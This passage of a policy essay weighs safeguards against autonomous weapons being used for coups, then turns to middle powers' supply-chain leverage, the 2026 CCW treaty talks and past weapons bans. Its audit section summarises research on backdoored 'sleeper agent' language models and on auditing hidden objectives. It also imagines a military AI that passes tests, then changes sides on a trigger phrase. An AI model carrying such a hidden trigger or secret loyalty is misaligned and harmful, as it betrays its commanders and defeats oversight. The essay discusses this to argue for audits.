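Another safeguard is to require several people to authorise certain actions, as many countries do for nuclear weapons. Who the people are matters more than how many there are. If five officials each have a 1% chance of refusing to support a coup, all five will agree 95% of the time. If they come from rival parties, the courts and the armed forces, and each has a 50% chance of refusing, all five will agree only about 3% of the time. By the same formula, winning over those five would be about as hard as getting 345 soldiers to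 obey when each has a 1% chance of refusing.

This suggests that a small group could replace much of the protection a mass army gives, as long as the leader cannot appoint or dismiss its members. That condition is hard to maintain. Leaders who fear coups often split their security forces into units that watch each other, but these units all answer to the same ruler. According to Peace Science Digest, Dworschak found that dividing forces for this reason affects defection differently from dividing them to let them specialise.

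Miller considered giving every citizen a cryptographic key and a vote on what the robots do. A majority could then use the robots against a minority, so he concluded that the robots would also need built-in limits to protect people's rights.

Collecting several signatures also takes time, which is a serious drawback during a missile attack. It makes more sense to require them only for rare decisions, such as sending the weapons into the country's own cities or changing whose orders the software accepts, and to let ordinary commanders fight enemy forces without them. A hidden backdoor would defeat this safeguard, because a plotter could use it to give orders without the signatures.

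### Limits on domestic use

Legislatures could ban the use of autonomous weapons against a country's own people. The United States has restricted the use of federal troops for law enforcement since 1878, but the Insurrection Act lets the president send them in under broadly defined conditions. Exceptions like this would weaken a ban on autonomous weapons, and any ban would depend on people being willing to enforce it.

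Manufacturers could program weapons not to arm themselves inside the country's borders. This limit might suit the United States, which expects to fight its wars abroad. It would be useless to Ukraine, which does most of its fighting on its own territory, and to any other state that wants the weapons for defense against an invasion. In these countries, the law would have to distinguish enemy forces from citizens, but a government planning a crackdown would probably call its opponents foreign agents or terrorists.

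Keeping the police and the army separate would help more widely. If the police are human and have no access to military AI, the government still depends on people for daily control of its cities, even if machines guard the border. These officers could not stop an army of machines, but they could refuse to carry out the arrests and searches that follow a coup.

### What an auditor could find

Independent auditors could check the software before the army uses it and examine its records afterwards. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that nobody can lawfully use a system whose effects they cannot reasonably foresee, and that records of what a system recommended and which options a commander rejected can make commanders more accountable by supplying the necessary evidence. Such records should discourage an officer who expects to face a court, but they do little to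 discourage a coup plotter who expects to control the courts.

Checks before deployment are therefore more important, above all checks for secret loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour, at least in the largest models. A military model with a similar trigger could pass every test, then change sides when it received a certain phrase.

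Auditors can sometimes find an objective hidden in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), an Anthropic experiment, four teams looked for an objective that researchers had trained into a model. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. An auditor of military AI would therefore need much more access than an ordinary customer gets, and a way to confirm that the weapons run the version that passed the audit. This one experiment does not show that auditors would find an objective that a government or a skilled insider had tried hard to hide.

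A leader has little reason to accept any of these restrictions once the machines are in place and under his personal control. Legislatures and courts are better able to impose the restrictions while he still needs human soldiers, because soldiers can refuse to help him ignore the law.

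## What can states without autonomous weapons use as leverage?

Foreign states cannot legislate on what a government's autonomous weapons may do, as its own parliament can. Those without such weapons therefore have to bargain with something the owners need. According to premise 4, nothing they could offer or withhold would give them enough leverage.

### Weapons against wealth and general technology

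Pruet and colleagues argue that economic strength and widely useful technologies have often changed the balance of power more than any particular weapon. One of their examples is the marine chronometer, a clock that let merchant ships work out their longitude. It also let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them.

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, explain how this happens with "general-purpose technologies" such as electricity, which keep improving, find many different uses and bring their full benefits only when other things change around them. Factories gained little from replacing one big steam engine with one big electric motor, and much more later, when each machine had its own motor. Armies took decades to electrify for similar reasons, and they needed civilian engineers and companies to do it. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in battle in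 1904, but its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930, and its forces could not make full use of electricity.

Jeffrey Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) applies this idea to whole economies. He argues that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely gains more than the country that leads in inventing it. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of the book, Wellisz (2024) recalls that American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan would overtake the United States because it dominated consumer electronics and semiconductors. Japan never did, and Ding and Dafoe note that the United States got more economic benefit from computers than its industrial rivals, partly because its universities adapted better to the demand for computing skills.

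If Ding is right, a country without autonomous weapons could gain on one that has them by using AI better in its factories, hospitals and ports. But the theory gives countries with weak industries little reason for hope, because Ding and Dafoe expect countries that start behind to stay behind for a long time. The theory also describes changes that take decades, and a country has to survive that long to benefit.

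### Germany and Japan under American protection

West Germany and Japan survived the Cold War without nuclear weapons and became two of the world's three or four largest economies. Germany's central bank was the main model for the European Central Bank, and after 2010 Germany had more say than any other country over the terms of the eurozone's rescue loans. When the United States left a Pacific trade agreement in 2017, Japan led the effort to save it. Britain and France had nuclear weapons, but it would be hard to show that they had more influence than Germany over how Europe runs its economy.

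However, the United States protected both countries with its own nuclear weapons and stationed large forces in them, so they still relied on nuclear weapons, though not their own. Depending on American protection also made American demands harder to refuse. In 1986, under threat of trade penalties, Japan agreed to stop selling chips below cost and to open its own market to foreign ones. Economists disagree about how much this agreement contributed to the later decline of Japan's chip industry.

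Germany and Japan shaped the rules that others live under without having the decisive weapon, which is good evidence against the strong conclusion. But both had a protector, so their record is weak evidence that a state could do this without one.

A state without autonomous weapons could try the same bargain with a state that leads in military AI. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes a strategy in which a middle power commits fully to the American or Chinese AI ecosystem in return for guaranteed access and security, and gives up the leverage it might have had by acting together with other middle powers. The value of the bargain depends on whether the protector keeps its word. Patell and Guest identify two reasons to worry, though they are writing about American promises to adversaries. The first is that the more a state could gain by breaking a promise, the larger the penalty needed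 to make the promise believable, and a decisive lead in AI could make the gains enormous. The second is that leaders and their aims change. The United States had reasons to keep its promises to West Germany and Japan because it needed their bases, industry and support against the Soviet Union. A state with automated factories and an automated army might need much less from its allies.

### Who holds what

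The replacement times below are rough judgments, except for chip-making machines, for which analysts have published forecasts.

| Lever | Main holders | Time to replace it | Has a holder used it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | Netherlands, Japan | About a decade for China | Yes, against China, under American pressure |
| Advanced chips and memory | Taiwan, South Korea | Five years or more | Rarely |
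| Minerals | China for refining; Congo and others for mining | Several years | Yes, by China and Congo in 2025 |
| Energy and data-centre sites | Gulf states, among others | Two or three years for a data centre | Yes for oil, no clear case for data centres |
| Market access | European Union and other large markets | No quick substitute for lost customers | Yes, mostly on consumer products |
| Military bases | Dozens of host countries | Weeks to years | Yes |
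| Support as an ally | Members of NATO and other alliances | Years | Yes, usually to delay or bargain |

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index to measure how concentrated these supplies are. The index is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share of a market, so a market with a single supplier scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce it. The most advanced lithography, which prints circuits onto silicon, scores 10,000. High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, scores 4,174, equivalent to about 2.4 equal suppliers. The use of frontier AI models scores about 1,150, equivalent to nearly nine. That last score is misleading for international politics because most of those suppliers are in two countries. Calculated by country, the index for AI computing power is at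 least 5,850, based on the American and Chinese shares of 75% and 15% mentioned earlier.

Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and a single firm does close to 90% of the advanced packaging that joins AI processors to their memory. Taiwan has made little use of this leverage. In September 2025 it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's representative office, but suspended the limits two days later. Taiwan could hardly cut off the United States, whose weapons and possible help it would need in a war with China.

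South Korea makes over 60% of the world's memory chips, according to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026). When Washington restricted exports of chip technology to China, South Korea used this position to get temporary exemptions for Samsung and SK Hynix, which have large factories there. The exemptions gave the companies time to rearrange their investments, but South Korea did not use its leverage to change the policy itself. One of the three firms that make high-bandwidth memory is American, so South Korea could cause a severe shortage in the United States but not a complete one.

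**Minerals.** China, which probably already has autonomous weapons, has the most leverage over minerals. On Akimitsu's measure of concentration, gallium production scores close to 9,800 and rare-earth processing 8,100. China tightened its controls on rare-earth exports in April and October 2025, according to HIIA (2026), a Hungarian foreign-policy institute. Akimitsu found that for every mineral with reported reserves, the reserves were the least concentrated stage of supply and refining was the most. Countries with ore but no refineries therefore have less leverage than their reserves suggest. Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, halted exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas. The price of cobalt more than doubled. But minerals make up so little of the cost of finished products that Akimitsu considers only a complete loss of supply a serious threat.

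**Energy and sites.** Arab oil producers stopped selling oil to the United States and the Netherlands in 1973, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled. Data-centre sites are a newer and weaker source of leverage. According to BISI's *US-Led Tech Supply Chain Alignment 'Pax Silica'*, the United States brought Qatar and the United Arab Emirates into Pax Silica, its initiative to secure AI supply chains, in January 2026. Clancy and Naugle list electricity, water and skilled workers among the things a state can use to build up its own AI or hold back a rival's. A host could cut the power to a foreign data centre, but it would be left with idle machines that need foreign software and spare parts, and the next data centre would be built elsewhere.

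**Market access.** *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines AI middle powers as places that have no frontier developer but can influence how companies deploy models and what they have to prove about them. Italy did this in 2023, when it blocked ChatGPT for about a month until OpenAI improved its privacy information and age checks. The paper also cites a critic, Leicht, who argues that using domestic rules to constrain frontier development was always a marginal tool and is now counterproductive. Leicht's doubts look justified for weapons, because the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes and American drone swarms are not sold to European consumers.

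**Bases.** In March 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil. The United States rerouted a division and invaded from Kuwait less than three weeks later. When Uzbekistan told American forces to leave an air base in 2005, they left within about four months and used a base in Kyrgyzstan instead. A host can make a war slower and more expensive, but it can seldom stop one if a neighbour will take its place. This leverage may last longer than it seems, because most cheap drones have short ranges and someone has to launch them from nearby.

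**Alliances.** An ally can withhold troops, votes, intelligence or participation in sanctions. Turkey delayed Sweden's entry into NATO for about 20 months and won concessions on security and arms sales. It could do this because NATO admits new members only by consensus, so the same tactic would not work on a great power willing to act alone.

Several countries with this leverage are also building military AI. South Korea has developed armed sentry guns for its border, the German company Helsing makes AI-guided attack drones, and the United Arab Emirates has a large state arms group. In ten years, these countries' influence may come partly from weapons, so they will be poor evidence of what a state can do without any.

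### The Dutch machine that Washington controls

The Netherlands controls the strongest bottleneck of any smaller state because ASML, based in Veldhoven, is the only company that sells machines that print chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A machine has more than 100,000 components and costs $200 million to $300 million, according to The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*. ASML also makes older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which can produce fairly advanced chips if the manufacturer prints each layer several times.

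In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. American officials looked for a legal way to block the sale, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. Their rules applied only if American parts made up more than 25% of the machine's value, and an audit found that they did not. So the officials tried to persuade the Dutch in at least four rounds of talks. The secretary of state also lobbied the prime minister, Mark Rutte, and in July 2019 the White House gave Rutte an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. The licence had expired on 30 June, and the Dutch did not renew it.

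The United States later stopped waiting for Dutch consent. The Netherlands began requiring licences for its better DUV machines in September 2023. A month later the United States restricted two older models on its own authority, which it could do because they contained some American parts, according to XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*. Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for their country's sovereignty. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of those two models from the United States, but adopted the American wording. ASML predicted in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) that the change would harmonise export licensing.

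The controls have hurt China, though less than they might have. Chinese companies' share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024 as they stocked up on DUV machines. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate that they now have at least 340 of these machines. About 40% of the advanced chips they make with them work, compared with the usual 80%, so they have to make about twice as many for each usable chip.

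The American MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, would go further. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to match American restrictions on DUV machines, after which Washington could impose them itself, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in June to lobby against it. In a Bloomberg interview carried by The Straits Times as *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*, he said he wanted to keep sensitive technology out of the wrong hands, but that this had to happen voluntarily. His government formally rejected the bill in November.

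The lobbying had little effect. In early December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence legislation, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The bill reportedly contained one concession: ASML could service restricted machines in China with American permission, whereas an earlier version had banned servicing outright (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export controls rather than impose them on one another. He reportedly asked European ministers privately to be discreet, to avoid a backlash from Washington (Digi24, *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*).

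Influence over Dutch export controls has clearly run from Washington to The Hague. The Netherlands has tightened its controls several times at American urging, and there is no public case in which it threatened to withhold a machine from the United States to get something in return. Such a threat would be risky, since ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, and the Netherlands relies on the United States for its defence. One could still defend the Dutch record as cooperation between allies who both worry about China. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* describes the Dutch and Japanese restrictions as only partly a response to American pressure, and the Dutch kept selling DUV machines for years when Washington would have preferred them not to.

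### Pooling the levers

States might be harder to coerce if they act together. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called on democratic middle powers to work together as the world order broke down. Emerson (2026) argues in *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and Why This Has Become a Global Necessity* that the idea can succeed only if the EU and its members play a major part.

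Other proposals apply the idea to AI, and each depends on a different condition:

- Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* wants middle powers to pool the capabilities that need scale while each keeps control of how it uses them. They would make binding, reciprocal commitments to buy from one another, and concentrate on AI for infrastructure, transport, health care and security, where buyers care more about control than about price.
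- Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) favours small coalitions that turn separate bottlenecks into "complementary leverage", which requires the members to trust one another.
- Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) includes specialising in one part of the supply chain among its four strategies. This works only while the specialty is hard to replace.
- Forethought, a research group, advises middle powers to secure access to frontier AI, build factories, robots and chip plants that AI will need, and keep any nuclear forces they have. It does not recommend building their own frontier AI. The later part of its plan requires that superintelligent AI, once somebody builds it, refuses to crush them.

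*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that states that control chip supplies could use them to discourage unsafe AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China run the agreement through an executive council, which might later admit states with "specific leverage over AI development". Control of a bottleneck in the chip supply might therefore earn a smaller state a seat, but the United States and China would decide whether to offer it.

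How much a supplier state needs coalition partners depends on whether their products are complements or substitutes. An AI chip needs lithography, packaging and memory, so the Netherlands or Taiwan could disrupt production alone and would need partners mainly to share the burden of any retaliation. If buyers can switch suppliers, as they can for some memory, withholding works only if every major supplier joins in. A coalition that depends on American companies cannot put pressure on the American government.

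Retaliation is the harder problem. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of key decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, European carmakers ran short of simple chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. A coalition would need a fund or a trade guarantee to compensate whichever member was hit first. None of the four proposals above makes such compensation its central condition.

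Dye (2026), in *The Chances for a "Middle Powers" Strategic Alignment Don't Look Good*, doubts that middle powers share enough ideology to hold a deep coalition together. Their actions so far support him. Semafor's *Middle powers chart new alliances, pivoting from US and China* (2026) reports trade agreements, such as Australia's with India and Peru, that reduce dependence on the two largest economies but don't commit any country to withholding anything. The Quincy Institute's *Workarounding While the International Order Fractures* is more favorable to such arrangements. It argues that states can work with Washington or Beijing when it suits them and build separate channels that improve their bargaining power. This requires less of the members than a coalition does and is more likely to happen.

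### Can an owner seize, buy or outgrow the lever?

Critics of all these plans can reply that leverage works only while the other side cannot seize its source. An army of autonomous weapons could seize a mine, an oilfield or a port. A chip factory is harder to capture in working order, because it needs constant supplies, software and engineers from abroad. ASML can reportedly disable its most advanced machines in Taiwan remotely, and ASML itself relies on 5,100 suppliers. An invader could destroy this supply network much more easily than run it, so the difficulty of running it protects the holder only if the invader wants the chips more than it wants to deny them to a rival.

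Buying another country's technology companies, or attracting their investment, is cheaper than invading. In 2014 Google bought the British AI company DeepMind, which became one of the world's leading frontier laboratories. American subsidies and tariff threats have helped persuade the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC to plan $165 billion of investment in Arizona. Every advanced factory that opens there reduces what the United States would lose if it were cut off from chips made in Taiwan. Governments can block such sales and limit which technology their companies move abroad, but a government that depends on the other country for its defence will find that difficult.

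States that own autonomous weapons can also outgrow their dependence on others. Before the First World War, Germany needed natural saltpetre, mostly from Chile, to make explosives. The Haber-Bosch process then let it make the key ingredient from nitrogen in the air. Pruet and colleagues cite this as an example of a technology that removed a dependence and unsettled the relationships built on it. Using a dependence as leverage tends to speed this up. After China cut rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan paid for new supplies from Australia and reduced China's share of its imports from about 90% to about 60% over the next decade. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, as foreign controls tightened.

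Lithography has resisted this longer than most technologies. Chinese engineers completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, partly by reverse-engineering ASML's, according to Jacobs in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. It produced the right light but no working chips. The official target for chips is 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Producing machines in quantity takes much longer. Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, used ASML's history to forecast commercial Chinese EUV machines in the late 2030s and immersion DUV machines, the more advanced DUV type, in the mid-2030s. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, reports that China makes five lithography machines a year, while ASML makes 130.

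Those forecasts are based on how fast people have developed such machines. Suppose replacing ASML would take 12 years, half for research and half for building and testing. If AI made only the research ten times faster, the total would fall to 6.6 years. It could fall further if robots also sped up the building. The state with the most advanced AI would be most able to do this, so this leverage would weaken fastest against the state that others most needed to restrain.

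Chip controls also act slowly. They limit the AI that a state with autonomous weapons can train and run in future years, but they don't affect the drones and chips it already has. Withholding maintenance works faster. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that without ASML's servicing, Chinese factories would see their yields decline within 12 to 18 months. Even that would be far too late in a six-week war, when a small state under attack would get more help from an ally's air defences than from having the world's only EUV factory.

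States that control a supply bottleneck have the most to gain from bargaining early, while replacing their supplies would still take years and no owner of autonomous weapons has a decisive lead. They could trade continued supplies for things that would outlast the bottleneck, such as guaranteed computing power on their own soil, shares in the companies that build frontier AI, or a binding treaty. Forethought mentions an unusual way to enforce such a deal: placing American data centres where other countries could easily attack them. An owner that broke its promises would then risk losing the data centres that made it strong, but it would have to agree to this arrangement before it was strong enough to refuse.

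## Can states without autonomous weapons set rules that the owners follow?

States without autonomous weapons greatly outnumber the owners, and many have spent more than a decade asking for a binding treaty, which would outlast any bottleneck in the supply of chips. If this majority could set rules that the owners followed, premise 4 would fail without anyone having to withhold machines or minerals. The latest test came in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, when the 128 states in the CCW held their five-yearly review conference.

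### What the experts had agreed

The delegates already had a text, a set of "elements of an instrument" that a group of government experts had adopted by consensus in early September after meeting for 30 days over three years. The group's Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the elements at a preparatory meeting that month, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and confirm that the laws of war apply to it. They also require human judgment and control to ensure its use is lawful, list ways to reduce the risks, and address who is responsible when something goes wrong.

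The group reached consensus partly by deleting provisions from the draft. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States, among others, weakened the text. The final version no longer covers the design and development of the weapons or mentions ethics or whether a weapon's behaviour is predictable and explainable. According to RBC-Ukraine, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours on amendments and removed a requirement that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike.

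The words "judgment and control" remained, but Russia told the preparatory meeting that each state should decide what form control takes. A rule that each government interprets for itself is about as strict as the American requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has never had an agreed meaning.

### Five days and a night in Geneva

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to negotiate a binding treaty and finish within a year. The United States proposed spending five years on a non-binding document.

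On the first morning, Russia objected to the role of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, in the debate. No other state backed the objection, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, but the conference could not adopt its agenda without Russia's agreement. Delegates spent much of the week in closed, informal meetings. On the last night, they had to leave the main hall so that technicians could set up the opening ceremony of the world chess championship. Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* describes how they continued in a smaller room and, for a while, on a staircase.

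By then the main draft had become quite modest, proposing talks on a framework protocol that would mostly write down how existing law applies to these weapons. One diplomat said only a single delegation was still actively opposing negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, insisted that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries stood behind Russia.

Early on Saturday morning, the conference settled for having the expert group "elaborate" an instrument by consensus over the next two years and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible, according to A News. Beatrice Fihn, who runs an advocacy group for international law, called it "pushing the can down the road" in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI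 killer robots* (2026).

Fihn's argument is stronger, because the consensus rule will still apply in 2028, so a state that blocked a treaty this time can block it again. Nakamitsu is right, though, that drafting an instrument goes further than listing its possible elements, which is all the experts could do before.

### How many states want a treaty?

The number of supporters depends on what they are supporting.

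| What the states supported | Number of states |
|---|---|
| October 2026 UN resolution calling for negotiations on rules | 163 |
| A legally binding instrument in principle (campaigners' count, August 2026) | 130 |
| Binding rules within a fairly short time (press reports, November 2026) | About 100 |
| Moving to negotiations (campaigners' count, September 2026) | 76, including 70 CCW members |
| The proposal for treaty negotiations that went to the conference | 7 sponsors |

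The October vote took place in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Two years earlier, the full General Assembly had passed a resolution on these weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against (Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025)). The majority has stayed about the same size, but the United States and Israel have joined the states voting against.

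In Geneva, the United States, Russia and Israel again opposed binding rules, Khaama Press reports. The United States and Russia argue that existing law is sufficient, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Some supporters of new rules are developing autonomous weapons themselves. LB.ua lists Ukraine among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, although few countries have done more to put autonomy into drones. A requirement for human control might change little for Ukraine for now, since its operators still choose nearly all the targets. France and Germany also develop AI-guided weapons. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* reports that both were among 42 states that said in September 2025 they were ready to negotiate, along with Pakistan, Italy, Spain and Sweden.

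Reports conflict on what France and Germany wanted in November 2026. IBTimes UK, citing the American broadcaster NPR, puts them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing The Guardian, puts them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as weapons developers that preferred a non-binding agreement. In September, France's delegate said the next mandate could be for negotiations, but that France would work with everyone to find a mandate that all could accept. This may explain the confusion, because a government with that position can look like either a supporter or an opponent of binding rules.

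China's position is the hardest to determine. *Japan and U.S. block advancement in U.N. talks on autonomous weapons* (The Japan Times, 2021) reports that China told the 2021 review conference it was not against binding measures if states first agreed on definitions. The expert group has now agreed on a description of the weapons, which removes much of that reason for waiting. China abstained in October 2026, then signalled in Geneva that it was open to a protocol. It risked little by doing so, because Russia was certain to object.

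Some owners also refuse rules with no legal force. In February 2026 a summit in Spain on the responsible military use of AI produced a voluntary declaration, which only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused. More than 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed the previous summit's document in 2024, and China had endorsed the one before that. The refusals make it harder to believe that the owners would accept strict standards if the majority stopped insisting on a treaty.

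### A veto over a treaty that nobody has to join

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) makes decisions by consensus, so any member that owns autonomous weapons can veto a proposal. In 2021, Japan, the United States, Australia, South Korea, India, Russia and Israel opposed starting negotiations. Russia used its veto most openly in 2026.

The veto is odd because a CCW protocol binds only the states that separately agree to it. Russia could have let the others write a treaty and then stayed out. Its week-long obstruction of the talks suggests that it expects a treaty to harm its interests even if it doesn't join. Alternatively, obstruction may take so little effort that a government will do it for a very small benefit. India stated its concern more explicitly, telling the September meeting that states should avoid the "stigmatization" of new technologies.

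Consensus has occasionally produced a ban. In 1995 the CCW's members banned lasers designed to blind people, before armies had used them widely. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* presents this as a model. But armies could give up blinding lasers easily, because they had many other ways to stop a soldier and could keep the lasers they used for aiming. The CCW last placed new limits on a type of weapon in 1996, when it tightened its rules on landmines. Its only later protocol, from 2003, covers clearing unexploded munitions.

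States that want a treaty have several ways around the veto, including one in the convention itself. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), by Stop Killer Robots, explains that under Article 8 a majority of the members can require the UN to convene a conference on a new protocol. That takes 65 states, and 70 members already support negotiations. Panama suggested exploring this route in September. However, Article 8 also requires such a conference to adopt a protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", and states adopted the convention by consensus. The owners would surely argue that they could therefore still veto the protocol when the conference votes to adopt it.

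The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, is another route. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade in March 2013, its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3.

Any government can also invite others to its own conference. Minor (2025) points out in *Code and Conflict* that the host would control the starting text. Minor, who works for the campaign Stop Killer Robots, predicted that the CCW would never agree to negotiate a treaty because of its consensus rule, and as of the 2026 conference it has not agreed to.

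Canada and Norway have both started negotiations that led to weapons bans. Canada invited states to negotiate a ban on antipersonnel landmines in October 1996, after a CCW review conference had produced only weak limits, and 122 states signed the treaty fourteen months later. Norway began a similar process for cluster munitions in February 2007, after another disappointing review conference. States prepared the text at meetings in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, according to the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *2008 Final Document of Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008). They adopted it in Dublin in May 2008, fifteen months after the process began, which is good evidence against the American claim that an agreement on autonomous weapons needs five years.

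A conference outside the CCW would be quick partly because the most reluctant states would stay away, but it would also lose some of the treaty's supporters. South Africa wants negotiations but warned in September against moving them out of the convention, and South Korea and India gave similar warnings about splitting the talks.

### Three treaties the great powers never joined

Treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons offer evidence on whether such rules affect states that reject them. The landmine and cluster munition figures come mostly from campaigners' annual surveys, which rely largely on governments' own reports.

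| | Landmines (1997) | Cluster munitions (2008) | Nuclear weapons (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | About 160 | About 110 | More than 70 |
| Notable non-members | US, Russia, China, India | US, Russia, China, India | All nine nuclear states |
| Weapons members destroyed | Over 55 million mines | About 1.5 million munitions | None, as no member had any |
| Producers | From over 50 to about a dozen | 17 remain | No change |
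| Use by non-members | Rare for years, heavy since 2022 | Heavy in Syria and Ukraine | None, as before the treaty |

**Landmines.** The United States never joined the landmine treaty but largely behaved as if it had. It has exported no antipersonnel mines for profit since 1992, and it has used them only once since the Gulf War of 1991, in Afghanistan in 2002. The export ban came five years before the treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused it, though the campaign for the treaty may have helped. The political scientist Adam Bower argues in *Norms without the Great Powers* (2017) that the treaty changed what even states outside it considered acceptable. In most years of the 2010s, the campaigners' survey found only a handful of governments, such as Myanmar's and Syria's, laying new mines.

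This restraint broke down in a major war. Russia has mined large parts of Ukraine since 2022. In November 2024 the United States decided to supply antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, a treaty member that had promised not to use them. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, then rose to more than 6,000 in 2024.

**Cluster munitions** scatter small bombs over a wide area, many of which explode only when someone picks them up. Two months after the Dublin conference, the United States announced that from 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that left very few unexploded bombs. In 2016 it suspended deliveries to Saudi Arabia, and Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped making them, partly because political opposition had made sales difficult. But the Pentagon abandoned the 2018 deadline shortly before it arrived,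 and in 2023 the United States sent Ukraine large numbers of old cluster shells. Russia and Ukraine, neither of which has joined the treaty, have both used cluster munitions throughout the war.

**Nuclear weapons.** At the UN, 122 states voted for the nuclear ban treaty, and no state with nuclear weapons took part. The treaty has had no visible effect on the owners' arsenals. China had about 270 warheads when the treaty was adopted and about 600 by January 2025. The world's total has fallen, but mainly because the United States and Russia are still dismantling warheads they had already retired. Some investors have responded, including the large Dutch pension fund ABP, which decided in 2018 to sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons.

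The three bans affected non-members least where those states thought the weapon mattered most to their security. The United States has many substitutes for landmines and fewer for cluster shells, and other states' disapproval has never led it to consider giving up nuclear weapons. If autonomous weapons are as useful as premise 1 requires, their owners will treat a ban much as nuclear states have treated the ban on nuclear weapons. If the sceptics are right that autonomous weapons add little to remotely piloted drones, a ban could work roughly as well as the landmine ban, but states without the weapons would also have less to fear from them.

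### How stigma works, and when it stops working

A treaty can affect non-members by changing what others are willing to do for them. Members stop buying the weapon, so manufacturers lose customers. Banks stop lending to the manufacturers because the banks' customers complain or national law forbids it. Allies refuse to store or transport the weapon, which makes joint operations awkward. Politicians in the non-member country then find the weapon harder to justify at home. Textron's decision shows how this can work in a country that has rejected the treaty.

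Some of this pressure could work against autonomous weapons. The European states that might join a treaty buy a lot of drones and host American forces, and AI companies depend on civilian customers and employees who may dislike work on these weapons. But Russia and North Korea would be almost immune to complaints from banks and voters. Campaigners would also have trouble showing the public what was wrong. A child who has lost a leg to a mine is visible evidence against mines, but a house destroyed by an autonomous drone looks the same as one destroyed by a piloted drone.

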